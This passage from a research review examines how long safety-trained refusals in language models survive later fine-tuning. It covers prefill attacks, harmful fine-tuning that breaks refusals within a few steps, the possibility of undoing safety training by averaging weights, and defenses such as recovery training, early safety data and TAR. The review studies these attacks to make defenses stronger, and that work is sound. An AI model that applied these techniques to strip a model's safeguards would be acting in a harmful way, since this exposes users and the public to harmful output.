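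If safety training had the same effect, it would protect refusals against some attacks much more than others. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply with a request, and complies with probability p. A small step of SFT on compliant answers raises the log-odds of complying in proportion to 1 − p. A small step of simple reinforcement learning that rewards compliance raises them, on average, in proportion to p(1 − p), because the model is rewarded only when it complies.

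| Chance of complying | Speed under SFT | Speed under reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.001 |

At 50%, SFT is only twice as fast as reinforcement learning, but at 0.1% it is a thousand times as fast. An overconfident refusal could therefore hold up well against reinforcement learning but offer little protection against an attacker who supplies the harmful answers. That attacker could also use SFT for a few steps and then switch to reinforcement learning.

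Rejuvenation would also work as an attack. Perin and colleagues made refusals last longer by moving a model's weights further from those of its base model, and averaging the two sets of weights moves them back. Anyone who has both sets could use averaging to undo half of the weight change from safety training without harmful data, and might also make the model easier to retrain.

### Weight decay and rewards that follow the answers

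Training choices other than length also affect plasticity. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) examines weight decay during pre-training, which multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. The usual λ is 0.1, but models with up to 4 billion parameters learned later tasks better when λ had been between 0.3 and 1.0. One OLMo model had a slightly worse pre-training loss at 0.3 than at 0.1 (2.621 against 2.609) but did noticeably better after fine-tuning.

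One of the twelve later tasks was safety training, with 300 to 2,000 safety examples mixed into 20,000 ordinary instructions. Han and colleagues report the same benefit on this task, so a more plastic base model can learn safe behavior more readily. They did not train the models further to see how long that behavior lasted.

The result probably doesn't apply to weight decay during safety training. In one of the OLMo setups, about 14,000 steps at an average learning rate of roughly 2 × 10⁻⁴ would shrink the starting weights by about 27% with λ = 0.1 and 96% with λ = 1, if nothing else changed them. A safety stage of 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ would shrink them by 0.1% with λ = 0.1. It is therefore unsurprising that varying weight decay made no noticeable difference when Westover and colleagues implanted backdoors.

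Training can also make a model more plastic. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, borrowed a design from research on learned helplessness, in which two animals receive the same electric shocks but only one can stop them. Schulz trained pairs of identical copies of a small Qwen model on a two-button game. One copy earned rewards for a particular sequence of presses. The other received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it pressed. Both then learned a new version of the game.

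The copies that controlled their rewards learned faster in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.0 percentage points of expected reward over the test (95% interval 2.8 to 5.2). Schulz added reference copies with no reward learning to find out whether having control had helped or lacking it had harmed. The difference was mostly a benefit of control, since copies with control gained 3.8 points more than the reference copies, while copies without it gained 0.6 more, which is within the margin of error.

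Control also changed what the copies practiced, so a second experiment fixed the button presses in advance and gave both copies equal numbers of rewards. For one copy, the rewards always followed the same sequence, and for the other they followed no rule. The first copy learned a new three-step task faster in all 16 pairs, by 8.7 points.

Reinforcement learning with a consistent safety reward might therefore make a model quicker to retrain, which would help both an attacker and a developer who wants to repair the model. But the result was weakest in the test closest to an attack, where the new task rewarded the reverse of the original sequence. The advantage across eight new starting models was only 0.6 points, with an interval that included zero. This test is also hard to interpret because all the copies had kept practicing the reversed sequence in another game. Schulz used only one length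 of training, so we can't tell from this experiment how the effect changes with the amount of training.

### What the findings predict for an attack on refusals

The table applies each finding to a model with very heavy safety training, on the assumption that the same effect occurs there.

| Finding | Expected effect on adversarial fine-tuning | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive sensitivity | Refusals disappear in fewer steps, and other abilities suffer too | It appeared over hundreds of billions of tokens |
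| Sharpening as the learning rate falls | The same, if safety training is long and ends at a low rate | The clearest evidence concerns pre-training |
| Gradual loss of plasticity | Refusals disappear slightly more slowly | The effect is small and starts late |
| Poor reinforcement learning after 32 epochs of SFT | Much slower with reinforcement learning, little change with SFT | The training was in mathematics |
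| Rewards that follow the answers | Retraining is faster | The models and tasks were very small |

The first reason for caution is that safety training uses far fewer tokens than pre-training. Five epochs on 10,000 safety examples of 100 tokens each come to 5 million tokens. The drop in OLMo-1B appeared over 700 billion tokens, or 140,000 times as many. Safety training could still change a model more per token, because it repeats examples and pushes the model toward one narrow kind of answer. The 32-epoch experiment is probably better evidence about that possibility than any study of pre-training.

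Learning rates make the comparison less clear. Safety training normally uses much lower rates than pre-training, and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* argues that low rates allow a model to become sharper. In that respect, a safety stage could continue the last phase of pre-training. It is unknown whether a few thousand steps are enough for this to matter.

The approximation based on distance and curvature may also fail for refusals. Watts and colleagues leave out the slope of the loss because long pre-training makes it small, but the loss on refusals may still have a noticeable slope after a short safety stage. Training on harmful answers to requests the model was trained to refuse pushes the weights almost directly up that slope. If the slope in that direction is g and the curvature is κ, the slope contributes more to the damage than the curvature until the weights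 have moved a distance of 2g/κ. Early in an attack, sensitivity in the sense of curvature may therefore matter less than how strongly the new data conflict with the old.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make Mistral and Qwen models safer, then tracked their safety reward as fine-tuning on Alpaca increased their KL divergence from the safety-trained versions. Safety training that sought a flat reward landscape preserved the safety reward better. Weakening the KL penalty, which let the models move further during safety training, helped this method find flatter solutions that lasted longer under fine-tuning. Moving a model further during safety training therefore doesn't necessarily make its refusals more sensitive, at least when the training also aims for flatness.

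### Measuring both effects in the same models

No published study appears to have measured both the loss of refusals and the speed of new learning in models with different amounts of safety training. Han and colleagues come close in an appendix, but they measure how well models retain commonsense reasoning rather than refusal. They compare this retention with how well the models learned reasoning tasks, and find that more plastic models sometimes retained less.

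Results from Perin and colleagues' extrapolated models and Jagadeesh and colleagues' beneficially trained models suggest that safety can last longer without greatly impairing new learning. But neither study reported how fast models learned after several different amounts of safety training.

A study that measured both would also need to define lost safety carefully. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tested models after each epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca, using one judge for harmful answers and another for compliance. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, harmful answers became less common between the first and fifth epochs, while compliance rose overall. A model can stop refusing and still give a harmless answer, so counting only refusals could exaggerate the loss of safety.

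The comparison Watts and colleagues use for general ability would also work well for refusals. Researchers would give copies of a model different amounts of safety training, fine-tune each copy at several learning rates on a new task unrelated to safety, and compare the copies at equal loss on that task. If heavy safety training makes refusals more sensitive, the heavily trained copies should have lost more of them by that point. If it reduces plasticity, those copies should need more steps to reach that loss. Fine-tuning the copies separately on harmful answers would show which effect matters more to an attacker.

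## Deeper refusals and earlier safety data

If safety training changes the wrong part of an answer, or comes too late, more of the same training may not make the learned behavior much more durable. Several studies have tested these possibilities by changing the content of the safety examples or when they appear in training. Many of these changes also added safety data, so it is often unclear whether an improvement came from the new kind of training or from the extra data.

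### Refusals a few tokens deep

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which they call shallow safety alignment. Such a model refuses harmful requests because it nearly always opens with words such as "I cannot". If something makes it start differently, it goes on to give the harmful answer.

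They first showed how much a refusal opening alone can affect the rest of an answer. They gave harmful requests to two base models, which had no safety training, and began each answer with the opening words of a refusal.

| First words supplied | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
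| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

These models had already learned in pre-training that a response opening with a refusal seldom goes on to help. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making it more likely to open with a refusal.

To test whether real safety training does this, Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers. At each position in an answer, they calculated the KL divergence of the chat model's next-token probabilities from those of its base model. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the chat models made nearly the same predictions as their base models. Supplying the start of a harmful answer therefore raised the attack success rate (ASR) from near zero to more than 50%.

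Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer 50% of the time and completes 90% of those it starts, so it gives a harmful answer 45% of the time. Shallow training cuts the start rate to 0.1% and leaves the completion rate at 90%, while deep training also cuts the completion rate to 1%. Both models now look safe, giving harmful answers 0.09% and 0.001% of the time. But if later fine-tuning restores only the start rate, the shallowly trained model gives harmful answers 45% of the time again, while the deeply trained model gives them 0.5% of the time.

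More of the usual training would probably not make refusals deeper. SFT examples don't begin with a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse from the first word almost never produces a harmful start, so it gets almost no training in recovering from one. Longer training would make the model more likely to open with a refusal but would change little about the rest of the answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) also traces shallowness to the way models learn and generate text token by token, and suggests that it causes weaknesses beyond vulnerability to attacks on the opening words.

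Shallowness may also explain why harmful fine-tuning works so fast. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss and gradients were largest at the first few tokens, where the chat model had given the harmful answers the least probability, and fine-tuning changed its predictions most there.

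### Training a model to recover

To deepen the refusals, Qi and colleagues wrote examples in which the answer begins harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal. They trained the Llama-2 chat model on 256 of these recovery examples, leaving out the harmful start half the time and otherwise using its first 1 to 100 tokens. To preserve the model's usefulness, they also included ordinary requests paired with its own earlier answers, and its usefulness fell only slightly. The training raised the KL divergence at later tokens and made the model much more resistant to attacks that don't change its weights.

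| Attack | ASR, original model | ASR, after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The gains under later fine-tuning were smaller. The recovery-trained model lost less safety than the original after benign fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning still broke its safety training, although its attack success rate stayed below the original's in several cases.

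The original model received no extra examples, so this comparison did not hold the total amount of safety training equal. A fairer control would have trained that model on 256 ordinary refusals for the same number of steps. However, Guo and colleagues added 256 extra examples and found that they don't reliably help by themselves.

Qi and colleagues also tested the importance of the opening by protecting it during later fine-tuning. Their modified loss multiplies the usual gradient for the token at position t by

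w = 2σ(β(log p_aligned − log p_current)),

where σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the two probabilities are those of the training token under the safety-trained model and the current one, and β sets the strength of the protection at that position. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was. If its log-probability has risen by 2, the weight is 0.04 with β = 2, which they used for the second to fifth tokens, and 0.90 with β = 0.1, which they used after the fifth.

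With this loss, training Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples raised its ASR to 4.6% instead of 88.9%. After training on SAMSum, the ASR was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the summaries were almost as good. Much of the damage from fine-tuning therefore seems to depend on changes to the first few tokens. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could use this loss, but an attacker with the weights would use the ordinary one.

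### Fifty steps on ordinary data

In a harder test of recovery training, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025, *Any-Depth Alignment*) fine-tuned a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B on Alpaca with LoRA, then supplied the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer. After 50 steps of fine-tuning, the model broke off and refused in 10% of cases, down from 90%.

Breaking off a harmful answer is harder than refusing a plain request, so the model could have lost this ability and still refused most plain requests. The result is compatible with the improved durability that Qi and colleagues found, but it shows that deep refusals can disappear as quickly as shallow ones. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the amount of recovery training, so more training might have made the ability last longer.

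Recovery training also became less effective as the harmful start of the answer grew longer. When that start was 500 tokens long, the recovery-trained Gemma refused 47% to 61% of the time across four test sets, while the original model refused at most 1.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this training only moves the point of failure further into the answer.

Harmful answers could still be identified from the model's activations after it stopped refusing. Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer, then applied a simple linear classifier to the activations there. They had trained the classifier once, on other conversations. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, it still detected more than 99% of harmful answers when the marker was placed 100 tokens into the answer. After harmful fine-tuning, it detected about 90%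 in Gemma and nearly all in Llama-2.

They take this as evidence that fine-tuning erases only the surface of alignment. The classifier may instead detect knowledge about harmful text, which a model could have acquired in pre-training. It also worked almost perfectly on a DeepSeek model that was much less likely to refuse, which suggests the signal doesn't depend on strong safety training. Testing the classifier on base models would help distinguish between the two explanations.

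### The same data at an earlier stage

The timing of the data may matter as well as its content. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) mixed some post-training data into pre-training. In their main tests of timing, they pre-trained 135-million-parameter models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained them on music text and then fine-tuned them on chemistry text. They measured the loss on unseen music text, so their results concern subject knowledge, not refusals.

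In the first experiment, all the models continued post-training until they stopped improving. Models that had seen more music text during pre-training were no better at predicting it immediately after post-training, but they were better after the chemistry training. The models did not all see the same total amount of music text, because early exposure added up to one extra pass over the music data.

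In the second experiment, every model saw the music data exactly once. Each model saw a fraction of it during pre-training and the rest in post-training, except the control, which saw all of it in post-training. Models that saw a larger fraction early were worse at music straight after post-training but better at it after the chemistry training, so they lost less. The best fraction is unclear, because Feng and colleagues say both that retention improved consistently with larger fractions and that the best split was between the extremes.

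This is good evidence that the amount of data alone does not determine durability. But the models saw the early data mixed with general text. Mixing 1% of general text into post-training also reduced forgetting, so part of the early data's benefit may come from the mixing rather than the timing.

The proposed explanation uses a two-layer linear network, as in Springer and colleagues' work on overtraining. The strength of a feature in such a network is the product ab of two weights, one in each layer. If the target strength is s and the loss is ½(s − ab)², gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to

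change in a: b(s − ab)

change in b: a(s − ab).

If both weights are zero, training can't change either one. Pre-training on general text leaves the features that only the music task needs at zero, so later music training can't build them and has to alter features that other tasks share. Chemistry training then overwrites those shared features. Early exposure builds separate music features, which remain unchanged during chemistry training because chemistry text doesn't activate them and they receive no gradient.

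Mixing a small fraction of the post-training data into pre-training can be enough for the network to learn a feature early. If the feature has strength β in the post-training task, mixing in a fraction α of that data gives it an effective strength of αβ during pre-training. For example, if the network learns features stronger than 0.1 and β is 10, any fraction above 1% is enough.

In this theory, no amount of post-training can make up for a missing feature. This holds less strictly in real networks, because their weights are seldom exactly zero and long post-training could slowly build new features. The theory also implies that early exposure should help immediately after post-training, but the first experiment did not show this benefit. For refusals, the theory suggests that early exposure protects against benign fine-tuning, which seldom includes harmful requests. An attacker who trains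 on harmful requests would activate the separate features and could overwrite them.

### When to start safety pre-training

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and varied when they introduced safety data: at the start, after 20% or 60% of pre-training, or never. The safety data included harmful web pages that another model had rewritten to explain the dangers, and harmful requests paired with refusals. All the models then received the same instruction training, which included refusals, and one epoch of fine-tuning on GSM8K.

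The best starting point after the mathematics training is uncertain. The paper's summary supports starting between 20% and 60%, but its description of the results after fine-tuning supports starting at 0% or 20%. Only 20% fits both accounts.

Models that started safety data later also received less of it. The model that started at 20% of the run had it for the remaining 80%, and the one that started at 60% had it for 40%. If the 20% start really beat the 0% start, the model with more safety data was slightly less durable, but the benefit of the later start could equally come from learning general text first. No control used the same safety data only in post-training.

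### Documents about well-behaved AI

Developers can also try to influence how a model expects AI systems to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) generated stories, articles and other documents in which AI systems face a temptation and make a good or bad choice. These documents made up about 1% of the training text for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each test question described a scenario and offered one good action and one bad one.

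Before post-training, the model without added documents chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model with good examples chose it 9% of the time. On questions from a separate source, which had no matching documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. All the models then went through the same post-training, with about 150,000 safety examples in SFT and 26,000 safety pairs in DPO. Afterward, when given a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model without the documents chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the model with them chose it 9% of the time.

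Tice and colleagues describe this as better than post-training alone, but the models they compared did not receive equal amounts of alignment data. The model with good examples was trained on about 5.5 billion extra tokens of them, and no control used the same documents only in post-training. The post-training data also mostly concerned requests for harmful help, while the documents and the test questions concerned deception, power-seeking and similar behavior. The documents may have helped because they covered the tested behavior, regardless of when they were used in training.

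A second comparison varied both the timing and the amount of good examples. Adding about 500 million tokens of them at the very end of base-model training led to 15.2% bad choices after post-training, compared with 13.2% when ten times as many tokens were spread throughout. The smaller, later addition worked almost as well, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety data must come early. Tice and colleagues say the effect of their documents persisted through further benign training, but the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

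OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the late version in a model about the size of o4-mini. Midtraining is a stage between pre-training and post-training that still uses a language-modeling objective. During this stage, one copy of the model trained on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good examples, a second on a similar amount of bad examples, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without safety training.

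On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the copies ranked as expected, though the differences were smaller. In most of the more realistic conversations, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the averages for all three were indistinguishable. This is a fair test of the documents' content because the amounts of good and bad documents were equal, but again no control received the documents in post-training. OpenAI measured the effects after reasoning training and did not test fine-tuning aimed at reversing them.

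Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, varied the amount of midtraining from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, in models with up to about 110 billion parameters. The models chose ships for an imaginary trading company, either by following a charter of rules or by maximizing profit. Midtraining documents described one of these motives. The researchers then trained the models on 8,192 example decisions in which both motives led to the same choice, and tested them on decisions in which the motives conflicted.

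After midtraining on 190 million tokens about the charter, the largest model followed it 90% of the time. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the fine-tuning examples with decisions that favored profit, that rate fell to 13%. The effect of midtraining toward profit weakened in the same way, from 92% to 46%. This sensitivity appeared across model sizes and amounts of midtraining, and the mix of fine-tuning examples affected behavior more than even large changes in the amount of midtraining.

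This is some of the best evidence that the amount of early training is a poor guide to how well its effects last. It is a limited test of reversal, though, because the conflicting examples came in the same fine-tuning that first taught the model to make these decisions. They may have kept the motive from forming instead of removing an established behavior. The models still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so this is another case in which training changed behavior without removing knowledge.

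When fine-tuning examples clearly demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, a control model midtrained on the same number of unrelated tokens learned those five as well as the charter-trained model did. Midtraining on the charter helped with the two rules the examples left out, raising compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion parameters. Midtraining may therefore be more useful for covering situations that post-training misses than for making learned behavior harder to reverse. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) instead puts safety and ordinary requests into midtraining, using the same reasoning format for both.

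### Safety checks inside the training text

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on safety reflections, includes the control missing from the studies by Tice and colleagues and by OpenAI. Li, Tang and colleagues split web documents into segments of up to 100 words and added a short verdict after each one, either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category. The text ends after an unsafe verdict. A model trained on this text should check its own answers in the same way and stop when they become harmful.

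Their main models have 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. The table shows how often models trained on reflections at different stages gave harmful answers under two attacks that leave the weights unchanged.

| Stages with reflections | Start of a harmful answer supplied | Optimized text added to the request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 21.2% |
| Pre-training only | 65.5% | 22.4% |
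| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% |
| Both | 7.5% | 2.9% |

Most of the gain came from post-training. Including a very large number of reflections throughout pre-training made the base model safer, but the benefit did not last when the post-training examples left them out. Ordinary SFT evidently removed the habit or kept it from appearing. Using reflections at both stages worked best, but that model was also trained on far more of them, so the comparison does not separate the effect of starting early from the effect of using more reflections.

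Both models mostly kept the habit under benign fine-tuning, but under harmful fine-tuning, the model with reflections at both stages kept it longer than the one with reflections only in post-training. These tests modeled a company that controls the fine-tuning, adds about 30 of its own SFT examples to the customer's data, and prompts the model to begin with a reflection. Without these measures, the ASR of the model with reflections at both stages was 20.75% instead of 0% after benign fine-tuning, and 79.5% instead of 7% after harmful fine-tuning. Reflections in pre-training therefore don't protect a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

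Li and colleagues also varied the length of text between reflections in smaller models. When the models were given a harmful start to an answer, 21.2% of answers were harmful with segments of up to 100 words, 39.4% with up to 300, and 33.0% with up to 1,000. More frequent reflection means more safety training, but it also gives the model more chances to check each answer. The researchers did not test these models after further fine-tuning.

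An experiment by Li and colleagues with invented drugs and symptoms helps explain why safe data may not be enough. The model was supposed to say what a drug does but refuse to name a drug that causes a particular harm. Li and colleagues removed every statement of the forbidden kind from the pre-training data. After benign fine-tuning, the model still answered 43.2% of the harmful questions, because it could work backward from permitted statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure". Adding reflections to the same filtered data reduced this to 2.2%. Removing all mention of harmful outcomes also made the model safe, but reduced its accuracy on permitted questions from 73% to 54%.

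### Safety data that resemble the later task

Hsiung and colleagues compared safety datasets of equal size and found that those least similar to the later fine-tuning data usually gave the most protection. They also tracked this difference as Llama-2-7B trained on harmful examples. The table shows the share of harmful answers from models that had each received 1,000 safety examples.

| Fine-tuning steps | Most similar safety data | Random safety data | Least similar safety data |
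|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.7% | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| 5 | 73.3% | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| 10 | 77.7% | 78.0% | 75.3% |
| 15 | 83.3% | 80.0% | 78.0% |
| 20 | 82.0% | 79.3% | 79.0% |

All three models lost most of their safety within five steps, so the choice of data made only a small difference against this attack. The percentages match what a test of 300 requests would produce, which would give each a standard error of about 2.4 points. Any single gap in the table could easily be due to chance, so the case for similarity depends more on whether the results are consistent across models and tasks.

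Hsiung and colleagues suggest that when later training data resemble the safety data, both activate the same internal representations, so the later training changes the weights that safety depends on. Feng and colleagues explain the effect of early exposure in much the same way: a behavior survives if later training doesn't change its features. Both explanations predict the least protection against an attacker who trains the model on the requests it learned to refuse.

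Although the safety sets had equal numbers of examples, the least similar ones covered a wider range of similarity scores, so they may also have been more varied. This could have affected the results, because Huang and colleagues found that variety makes refusals last longer.

The similarity of the later training examples to one another also mattered. Hsiung and colleagues grouped harmless Alpaca examples by their representations in the model, then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a group made up of requests for lists. The share of harmful answers rose from 0% to 56.3%. Training on 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had picked for their similarity to harmful data raised it to only 40.7%.

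Developers rarely know how a customer will fine-tune a model, and safety data that differ from one task may resemble another. Hsiung and colleagues propose that a company with several safety-trained models could compare each model's safety data with a customer's data and offer the model whose safety data are least similar. They also advise keeping safety data private, because an attacker who has the data could build fine-tuning data to match.

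### Training against simulated attacks

Developers can also train directly for durability. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training, measures how harmful the model has become, and adjusts the original weights to reduce that harm. They reported that the safeguards withstood extended fine-tuning attacks. Later work found that this resistance depends on the test conditions. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found weaknesses in TAR and another defense, and *TamperBench* (2026) notes that studies of such defenses use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker, and measures of success. It is also hard to compare TAR with ordinary safety training at equal amounts of training, because each TAR update includes several simulated fine-tuning steps. With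 equal numbers of updates, TAR would use much more computation, so the comparison couldn't show whether the method or the extra computation made refusals last longer.
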